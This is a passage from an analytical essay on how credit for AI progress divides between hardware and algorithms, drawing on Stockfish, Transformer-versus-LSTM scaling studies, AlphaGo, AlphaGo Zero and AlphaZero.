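| 189 points as a fraction of the 631-point software gap | 30% |
| 189 of 568 points (189 + 379) | 33% |
| 189 of 820 points (189 + 631) | 23% |
| 3 of 8 doublings of computation | 37.5% |

The difference between 33% and 23% comes from the rating scale. Self-play exaggerates the software gain, which makes hardware's share look smaller. The 189 points also come from games between two versions of Stockfish, so they may be exaggerated. If self-play had inflated both gains by the same factor, hardware's share would be 23% on either scale.

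The last row counts doublings of speed instead of rating points. An eightfold speedup is three doublings, and the 32-fold handicap that made the two versions equal is five. Software was therefore worth five doublings and hardware three, which gives hardware 37.5% of the credit.

The doublings also help check the other figures. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from the first three, or 63 each. If the next two were worth the same, the software gap would be 315 points, and hardware's share in points would also be 37.5%. A gap of 379 points requires the last two doublings to be worth 95 points each, and a gap of 631 requires 221 each. Chess programs usually gain less from each further doubling, as Hippke found with Stockfish 8. The 631 points were therefore almost certainly measured on a different scale from the 189, which makes 23% the least credible of the three shares. Even the 379 points don't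 fit perfectly, perhaps because CCRL used much longer games and many different opponents.

The uncertainty in the 32-fold figure is probably larger than Hippke's range of 30 to 35, which would change hardware's share by only about half a percentage point either way. Hippke's example match had 100 games, and a level score over that many games leaves a margin of up to about 70 rating points either way, or roughly one doubling. Every game also lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected similar results in longer games but had not tested them.

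Hippke also did not measure one of the four combinations, Stockfish 13 on the faster machine. The total of 568 assumes that Stockfish 13 gains the same 189 points from that machine as Stockfish 3. If it gains only 120, because a stronger program has less left to improve, the total is 499 points, and hardware's share is 38% if counted first and 24% if counted second. If it gains 250 instead, because its developers adapted it to faster machines in the way Christiano described, the shares are 30% and 40%. The same kind of choice arises in dividing the gain of a reasoning model such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet between its training and its longer thinking.

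### Improvements that grow with computing power

The interaction can be much larger in language models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared two neural network designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The older design, the LSTM, reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward from word to word. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the basis of today's language models. The researchers trained small versions of both on web text and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better.

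They stated the Transformer's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the LSTM's training compute would have to increase for it to reach the same loss. This factor was 6.3 for small training runs and 26 for larger ones. A newsletter from the research group Epoch AI gives the training compute for the two measurements as about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations).

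The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each with a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is the training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model could avoid. In a revised version of the paper, α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To keep up, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The revision also changes the starting advantage from 6.3 to 7.9, which at this rate becomes about 30 when compute grows thirtyfold.

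With curves like these, the gain from software depends on how much compute is used. In the first version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, their estimate for the largest models of 2025, and found a total algorithmic gain of 21,400 times over the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, reports that the same algorithms give a gain of only 155 times if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

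These figures fill in another two-by-two table. Compute grew by a factor of 200,000 between the two levels. Multiplying this by the algorithmic gain of 21,400 gives the total gain, measured in the compute an LSTM would have needed. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the total on a logarithmic scale, where it equals 9.6 tenfold steps. Algorithms account for 4.3 of these steps, or 45%, if compute is counted first, but only 2.2, or 23%, if they are counted first. The Shapley value gives them 34%.

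The interaction can also make a single invention look like steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, a standard estimate will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms stayed the same after the switch.

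The rate of progress depends on which older method is chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of larger and larger Transformers, all with the same modern design. Their algorithmic efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when compared with ordinary Transformers.

Much of this rests on a long extrapolation. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a millionth of the level at which Gundlach and colleagues state their results. A small error in the difference between the two exponents therefore produces a very large error in the estimated gain. The estimated gain by 2023 is 3,360 times in the revised version, down from 6,930. Varying the difference by 25%, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives estimates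 from 485 to 35,860 times.

The comparison may also have disadvantaged the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs and could not search every setting at every size. Better settings might narrow the gap or change how it grows with scale. The experiments also held the training data fixed, so they could not measure gains from better data, which Epoch AI considers a plausible explanation for much of the progress credited to algorithms. The direct measurements are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range tested, but the factors in the thousands are much less certain.

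The same paper includes a real case of the problem with ablations. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later improvements to the Transformer, such as a newer way of encoding word order. Multiplying the gains measured one at a time gives an expected difference of 3.43 times, but reversing all four together made a difference of only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might work worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts do not suit it.

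Some improvements do almost nothing until machines and models reach a certain size. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the Transformer that saves memory. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became important once models were large enough for memory to limit them. Josephson calls hardware and algorithms complements for this reason. But his team tested only one fairly small model and relied partly on published work to decide which improvements need scale.

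A careless division of credit can also count the same gain twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and problems in connecting them reduce the figure to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%, which makes the system 1.5 times faster. Measuring hardware growth by the number of chips already assumes that the new chips work as well as the old ones, so multiplying that growth by 1.5 to credit software counts the engineers' work twice.

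### Explaining a result and improving it

Some people ask for a percentage to learn what made a result possible, while others want to know what would improve it next. In the invented table, a rating of 2500 requires both the new program and the new machine, so each was necessary whatever its share. A split of 60% to 40% hides this because it suggests that either one could have produced its part alone.

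Someone deciding what to do next needs to know how much another improvement would add and what it would require. Past shares of credit are a poor guide to either. Hardware may have supplied about a third of the progress from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, but in Hippke's tests of Stockfish 8, doubling the speed added only about 24 points at the top of the tested range. For a developer at that level, an idea that adds 30 points on the same machine would help more than a computer twice as fast.

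The switch from LSTMs to Transformers raises a similar difficulty. It accounts for most of the algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, but nobody can make that switch again. They point out that progress measured against an old method can continue at any rate without implying any improvement over current models.

Forethought draws two opposite forecasts from the same history for a world in which compute stops growing, and is unsure which is right. Algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the future resembles the past, progress at fixed compute will be slower than earlier estimates suggested. But the largest machines may already be big enough to make use of algorithms that were useless on smaller ones, and progress could then be faster.

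A shortage of hardware can also make better algorithms more valuable. Josephson cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developers had limited access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson credits the difference largely to changes in the model's design and arithmetic precision, but adds that the most important changes work best at large scale. DeepSeek's engineers therefore still needed a large computer to get the full benefit.

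## Was AlphaGo a new method, or known methods with more hardware?

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search method from 2006, and it ran on far more hardware than earlier Go programs. Many observers credited the networks for the advance. Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied the pace of AI progress, asked how much of it came from hardware, data and effort.

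### Why Go seemed to need knowledge

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 plies, compared with 80.

These numbers make full-width search impractical in Go. To look 12 plies ahead in chess, as Deep Blue did, alpha-beta search has to score about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, positions at that depth in the best case. In Go, it has to score about 2 × 250⁶, or 490 trillion. At Deep Blue's average speed, the chess search would take half a minute and the Go search 45 days.

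A program could search less deeply if it could judge the positions where it stopped, but Go has no equivalent of counting the pieces in chess. All stones are alike, and a large group is worth nothing if the opponent can capture it, which can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. The AlphaGo team recalled in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) that researchers had thought a good evaluation function for Go was out of reach. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the game (quoted by Thompson and colleagues).

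### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo methods score a position without an evaluation function. The program plays many quick, partly random games, called rollouts, from the position to the end and counts who wins. If Black wins 60 of 100 rollouts, the position scores 60% for Black. Programs that used rollouts alone played at a weak amateur level.

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, and separately Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, published versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results to decide where to look next. Each simulation has four steps:

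- Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree it has built so far, preferring moves that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
- At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
- It plays a rollout from there to the end of the game.
- It adds the result to the record of every move along the path.

After thousands of simulations, the program usually plays the move it has visited most. The tree is deep where moves have looked good and shallow elsewhere. This is a kind of selective search, but a neglected move can still get another visit. The method therefore avoids the worst fault of the early selective chess programs, which permanently discarded a good move if their filter wrongly rejected it. With unlimited simulations, the method converges on perfect play.

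Progress followed quickly. Thompson and colleagues report that the 2006 method brought a program to the level of an advanced amateur on a small board of 9 by 9 points. By 2015 all the strongest programs used it on the full board. The AlphaGo team ran a tournament with five seconds per move and put the programs on one Elo scale:

| Program | Processors | Rank on the KGS Go server | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
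| GnuGo (older search methods) | 1 CPU | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Fuego | 16 CPUs | not given | 1,148 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | not given | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | not given | 3,140 |

CPUs are ordinary processors, and GPUs are graphics processors, which suit neural networks. Kyu ranks are for weaker amateurs and dan ranks for stronger ones, and one amateur dan is worth roughly 230 rating points. Coulom's program Crazy Stone was good enough to play a serious match on even terms against the strong amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut. It won the first game by 1.5 points but lost the match, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*.

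Before AlphaGo was announced, several groups had also trained neural networks to predict strong players' moves in Go. The best network from outside DeepMind was right 44.4% of the time. Without any search, such networks won only 11% or 12% of their games against the programs Pachi and Fuego. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu at Facebook then combined a network with search in their program darkforest, whose best version reached 5 dan on KGS, two or three dan better than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

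### The parts of AlphaGo

AlphaGo's policy network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time.

A copy of the network then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After one day on 50 GPUs, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without searching, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

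The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind's first version, trained on complete human games, mostly memorized their results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network learns little from seeing them all. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network did nearly as well on both.

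AlphaGo also kept the rollouts used in older programs, with a small move predictor choosing the moves. The predictor matched the human move only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

The search combines all of these. In each position of the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average score so far, P is the probability from the policy network, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. Suppose that N is 100. One move has a probability of 0.4, 79 visits and an average score of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35. Another has a probability of 0.2, 19 visits and an average of 0, for a total of 0 + 0.50 = 0.50. The search tries the second move next, although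 the first has done better so far. As visits to the second move accumulate, its bonus shrinks, and it will need good results to keep attracting attention.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. If the network gives 0.2 and the rollout ends in a win, which counts as 1, the position scores 0.6.

A component's strength by itself was a poor guide to its value in AlphaGo as a whole. The search worked better with move probabilities from the original policy network than with those from the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected this was because people choose a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had taught the copy to concentrate on a single best one.

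### The 2016 ablations

DeepMind tested AlphaGo with different parts switched off, on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs and five seconds per move:

| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes (no search) | No | No | 1,517 |
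| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

Versions without the policy network use a simpler predictor based on hand-chosen patterns. The last row is therefore an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search program, and the two networks together add 1,433 points to it. If the policy network is added first, it adds 959 points and the value network adds 474. In the other order, the value network adds 620 and the policy network adds 813. Each network adds less when it is added second, so their contributions overlap a little. Averaging the two orders gives the policy network 62% of the gain.

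This is strong evidence that the networks mattered, but 1,433 points overstates their advantage over existing programs. AlphaGo's rollouts contained less hand-coded Go knowledge than those of its rivals, and the version that relied on rollouts alone was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone. The single-machine AlphaGo was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone.

The versions in the table also used different amounts of computation. Only the networks used the GPUs, so the version with neither network left all eight idle. AlphaGo's programmers could not have used the GPUs to make the program stronger without something like the networks, and the networks would have been too slow without the GPUs.

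Better knowledge also slowed the search, as it had in chess. DeepMind tried a larger policy network that processed each position in eight rotations and reflections and averaged the outputs. It predicted human moves slightly better than the network in the match version and won 69% of games against it without search. But it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, and with search it won only 5% of games.

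### More processors

A second set of tests varied the hardware, with two seconds per move. A search thread is one of the simulations running in parallel.

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 | 2,203 |
| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
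| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The strongest configuration rated 987 Elo points above the weakest, about the same as the gap between the single-machine AlphaGo and Crazy Stone. Adding a second GPU accounted for more than half of the 987 points, probably because one GPU could not keep up with 40 threads. Going from one full machine to the largest cluster multiplied the GPUs by 35 and the CPUs by 40 but added only 278 points, or about 53 per doubling of hardware. These games were between versions of the same program, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of more computation.

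The cluster still made a difference to the match. DeepMind anchored its scale to Fan Hui's rating of 2,908, which puts the single machine about level with him. The version he faced used 176 GPUs and was rated 232 points above him, which gave it an expected score of 79%. At those odds, a program would win five games in a row 31% of the time, compared with about 2% for the single machine. The comparison with human players is rough, however, because it depends on only ten games between Fan Hui and AlphaGo, five formal and five faster, informal ones. Fan Hui won two of the informal games.

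### Brundage's three adjustments

Soon after DeepMind announced the result, Brundage argued that people should account for hardware, data and effort before crediting AlphaGo's method with the whole advance.

Brundage noted that in DeepMind's own tests, running the same software on more processors took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. He wanted to track the best play possible on a small computer separately from the best possible on a huge one, and comparing the largest version of AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixed the two. The fairest comparison would have been with darkforest on equal hardware, or with Crazy Stone or the new Zen on a cluster like DeepMind's. No one had run either. Brundage guessed that AlphaGo would still have been stronger, but by much less.

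The concern about data was that AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said the company wanted to try training from self-play alone. Brundage wrote that until it did, people might not know how much AlphaGo depended on the human games.

AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, including experts in computer Go such as David Silver and Aja Huang, while darkforest had one or two. We should expect some progress when a large, expert team works on a problem, so its success is weaker evidence about the method. Brundage also doubted the many reports that the victory had come a decade early. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go ratings and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years.

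Brundage later applied the same test to his own forecasts. In early 2017 he predicted that by the end of the year the best system for playing Atari video games would have a median score of at least 300% of a human tester's. A system called Ape-X reached 434%. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) counts the prediction as correct, but includes a caveat from the Atari researcher Marc Bellemare that Ape-X used far more computation than earlier systems. The best result with resources like those of 2016 was 223%, so the forecast was wrong by that standard.

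For AlphaGo, the adjustment for hardware is smaller than Brundage suspected, at least in comparison with Crazy Stone. With a single GPU and two seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone with five seconds. These ratings come from two tests with different time limits, but both tests gave AlphaGo's full single machine 2,890, so the scales match only roughly. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points in Go. At that rate, moving Crazy Stone from 32 CPUs to a cluster of 1,920, a factor of 60, would add about 440 points and bring it to about 2,370, still some 500 points below AlphaGo on one machine. As in chess, the rate includes some gains from software, so it probably overstates the effect of hardware.

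The same data are consistent with hardware mattering less in Go than in chess. Computing power explained 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess. Neither figure measures how much of the improvement came from hardware, but big changes in method, such as those of 2006 and 2015, would weaken the relationship between computing power and ratings.

Darkforest is the harder case for those who credit AlphaGo's success to a new method. It also combined a neural network with tree search, and a tiny team had brought it close to the best older programs within months. Without a test on equal hardware, no one can say how much of AlphaGo's lead over darkforest came from the value network and how much from DeepMind's machines and staff.

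### What was new

Most of AlphaGo's components existed before it. Coulom had added a predictor of human moves to tree search by 2007, and Sylvain Gelly and David Silver added a learned value function that year. Both were simple formulas that added up weighted features of the position. Deep networks for predicting Go moves appeared in 2014 and 2015, and the learning rule for self-play dated from 1992. Magnus Persson (2016), a Go programmer replying to the announcement on a mailing list, noticed how much old computer-Go expertise the paper used, but admired the design for drawing on three sources of playing strength.

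AlphaGo's clearest novelty was its value network, which gave Go the accurate evaluation function that researchers had thought impossible. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts played by the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. The team also found a way to run slow networks and fast rollouts in parallel without either delaying the other.

Outside experts mostly praised the combination. Bart Selman, quoted in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), called AlphaGo "the first clear hybrid of deep learning with an algorithmic search method". He considered it a bigger advance in AI than Deep Blue, though Deep Blue had beaten a world champion and AlphaGo had not yet. The ablations support calling it a hybrid, since every partial version was at least 474 points weaker than the whole, but darkforest makes "first" debatable. Stuart Russell, co-author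 of a standard AI textbook, was also impressed but noted that the best players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui.

DeepMind stressed that AlphaGo's networks learned from games through general-purpose methods, whereas Deep Blue had a handcrafted evaluation function. Francesca Rossi of IBM agreed that the techniques seemed general enough for other problems. But AlphaGo's networks also received hand-chosen facts about each position, such as how many stones a move would capture. These facts helped but were not decisive. When DeepMind gave the policy network only the stones and the recent moves, AlphaGo won 34% of games against the match version, making it about 115 Elo points weaker.

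Silver and colleagues also pointed out that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, because it chose and judged them better. But AlphaGo used far more computation on each position. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that it had 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. Their estimate adds together processors from different versions of AlphaGo, but the difference per position would still be large even if the estimate were much too high. Much of the extra hardware went into knowledge, in the sense of better judgment, rather than into examining more positions.

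The policy network is the best evidence that the method did not depend on search hardware. Without looking ahead, it was rated 1,517 points, higher than Pachi and Fuego. Crazy Stone was rated about 400 points higher than the network and beat it in 92% of their games. The ratings therefore do not support Brundage's claim that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed every existing program that used tree search.

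### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published the experiment Brundage had been waiting for. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without human games. Its only input was the stones on the board and their recent history. It used one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions, and it played no rollouts.

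The network starts with random settings, so its first games are nonsense. Before every move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so its choices can serve as lessons. Training then reduces

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of it, π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and p is the network's own probability for each move. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. If the network gave a move 30% and the search gave it 70% of its visits, training pushes the 30% upward. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

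The first version trained for three days and then played the exact program that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of that match. It won 100 games to none, using four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, against 48. A larger version trained for 40 days. DeepMind rated it with five seconds per move:

| Program | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
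| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals online) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not given | 3,055 |

Without looking a single move ahead, the new network came within 89 points of the version that had needed a search and 176 GPUs to beat Fan Hui. Search then added another 2,130 points. The 2016 and 2017 ratings can be set side by side, since both papers give AlphaGo Fan almost the same rating:

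| | Network alone | With search on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | 1,517 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 3,055 | 5,185 |

The strongest combination of network and search is rated 3,668 points above the weakest. If the better network is counted first, it accounts for 1,538 points of that gain, or 42%. If search is counted first, the better network accounts for 2,295, or 63%. The order matters again because search added more to the stronger network. The comparison is imperfect because the 2016 search also used a separate value network and rollouts, and the machines differed. The 2017 network had also learned by imitating searches, so "without search" describes only how it played.

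The table also doesn't show that dropping human games made AlphaGo Zero strong. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-chosen features and rollouts. It was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero added 327 more. Part of the improvement came from a better network design. In a separate test with the same training games, DeepMind found that a design borrowed from image recognition added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say that the change of algorithm made the system much more powerful, which leaves out how much the network design contributed.

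### Which doubts AlphaGo Zero answered

AlphaGo Zero's win over its predecessor resolved Brundage's doubt about hardware during play. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine, while its predecessor used 12 times as many chips of the same general kind, so extra processors cannot explain the result. Master, the version that played the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, had already needed less computation. Andy Okun, reporting from that match, relayed David Silver's statement that it used a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation. Silver and Hassabis credited the earlier gains in efficiency to hardware and the later ones to algorithms. This matches the order of events, since the chips changed from GPUs to TPUs before the software improved so much.

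AlphaGo Zero also addressed the doubt about human data. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on human games, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves but was the weaker player. In a commentary quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded that systems based on reinforcement learning can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. AlphaGo Zero contained little knowledge of Go beyond the rules, the scoring system, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating a position changes nothing.

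With AlphaGo Zero, the doubt about hardware concerned training rather than play. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game takes 150 moves, a single machine would have needed more than nine years, so DeepMind must have used the equivalent of about 1,100 machines at once. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, which had needed two GPUs for less than a week. Self-play had replaced human games as training data, but only a very large computer could produce the new games. DeepMind did not report how strong the program would have become with a small fraction of that computation, so the experiment does not show how much the algorithm could have achieved without it.

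The effort behind the program also remained unmeasured. The 2017 paper has 17 authors, including Fan Hui, and they could build on two years of work on earlier versions. Nobody had yet made Brundage's comparison with other Go programs on equal hardware. After the 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, however, that comparison mattered less for judging the final program than for judging the advance of 2015.

The claim that the method was general had to be tested on another game, because Go may suit these networks unusually well. David Silver and his team explain in their AlphaZero preprint (2017) that Go has simple moves, a symmetrical board and games that end only in wins or losses. Chess has none of these advantages, but AlphaZero learned to play it with the same method.

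## Does learning turn search into knowledge?

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random moves, so all of its neural network's knowledge about good positions came from games in which a tree search had chosen the moves. Belle and Deep Blue also combined search with knowledge, but people had supplied most of that knowledge. Search and knowledge are much harder to separate when a program gets its knowledge from search.

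### Keeping what a search finds

An older program discards most of what its searches find. Without the rule about the king and the pawn, for example, it has to search nine plies to find that the pawn will become a queen, and it has to repeat that search whenever a similar position comes up in another game. AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its searches. After enough training, the network can give such a position a high score at once, and the search can examine other positions instead.

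The training loop is essentially the one AlphaGo Zero used. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeatedly adding search to the network to build a stronger player, then distilling that player back into the network. Producing the games takes by far the most computation, because each position typically requires hundreds of network evaluations.

A better network also reduces the number of positions the next search has to examine. If the network can narrow the choice to three moves in every position, a search eight plies deep reaches 3⁸ = 6,561 end positions. With 35 moves in every position, an alpha-beta search to the same depth has to score about 3 million, even in the best case. Alex Bernstein's program of the 1950s also narrowed the choice of moves, but it used handwritten rules, while AlphaZero's network learned its filter from millions of earlier searches.

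### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while searching 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of its original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement reposted in Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. Both programs had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into how the program chooses when to spend more time on a move, and the fixed time made that work useless. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for its transposition table, although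 it was running 64 search threads. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) added that nobody outside DeepMind could check the result, because the company had not released the program.

DeepMind repeated the match under better conditions and published the results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in a leading computer championship. ChessBase reports that Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes for its hash table and also had endgame databases. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

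The new score of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, down from 100 for the 64% score in the first match. Some of that drop may come from the fairer settings, and some from the longer time limits, since strong programs draw more often when they have more time. Either way, the complaint about settings explains at most part of AlphaZero's advantage.

The complaint about hardware is harder to resolve. AlphaZero's machine had 44 processor cores, like Stockfish's, and four TPUs as well. DeepMind argued that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for, since Stockfish cannot use TPUs. DeepMind also gave AlphaZero a tenth of Stockfish's time, so it examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions, and AlphaZero still won. The shorter time would make up for the TPUs if they made the machine no more than ten times as powerful, but there is no agreed way to compare chips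 that do such different work.

### A small network in a fast search

In their match, AlphaZero and Stockfish differed in evaluation, search method and hardware. Stockfish's developers came much closer to changing only the evaluation in August 2020, when they added a small neural network of a type first used in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can recalculate part of the network after each move instead of all of it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

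The network learned from millions of positions that a program had evaluated with a search of moderate depth. Stockfish kept its usual alpha-beta search and used the network at the end of it, in place of the handwritten formula. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish then searched more than 50 million positions per second, half as many as before.

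Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the slower program was 93 Elo points stronger than the old version in 60,000 fast games, with a margin of error of about 2. In a second test, with eight search threads and twice as much time, it was 89 points stronger. Both versions had the same time on the same kind of processor, so these figures already account for the slower program searching fewer positions. They are some of the best evidence that learned evaluation improved chess programs, because most of the rest of the program stayed the same.

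Much of Stockfish's later knowledge comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero and one of Stockfish's main rivals. Stockfish's developers trained the networks of version 18, released in January 2026, on over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. Stockfish, which carries on the brute-force tradition, thus uses knowledge that Leela gained through self-play and tree search.

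AlphaZero's creators argued that its success cast doubt on the belief that alpha-beta search is inherently better for chess. Since then, alpha-beta with a learned evaluation has done very well. In September 2025, Stockfish beat Leela in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship by 36 wins to 21, with 43 draws, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Stockfish beat another program, Reckless, in the next season's final to win its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

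Leela has beaten Stockfish in shorter events, including a knockout cup. The gap between them depends on the conditions. The 2025 final implies that Stockfish leads by about 53 rating points, while a rating list from April 2026, quoted in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), puts the lead at 208. Leela runs on graphics processors and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so any comparison depends partly on which chips the organizers provide.

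### Grandmaster strength without search

Taking the search away tests more directly how much of it a network can absorb. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a Transformer to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

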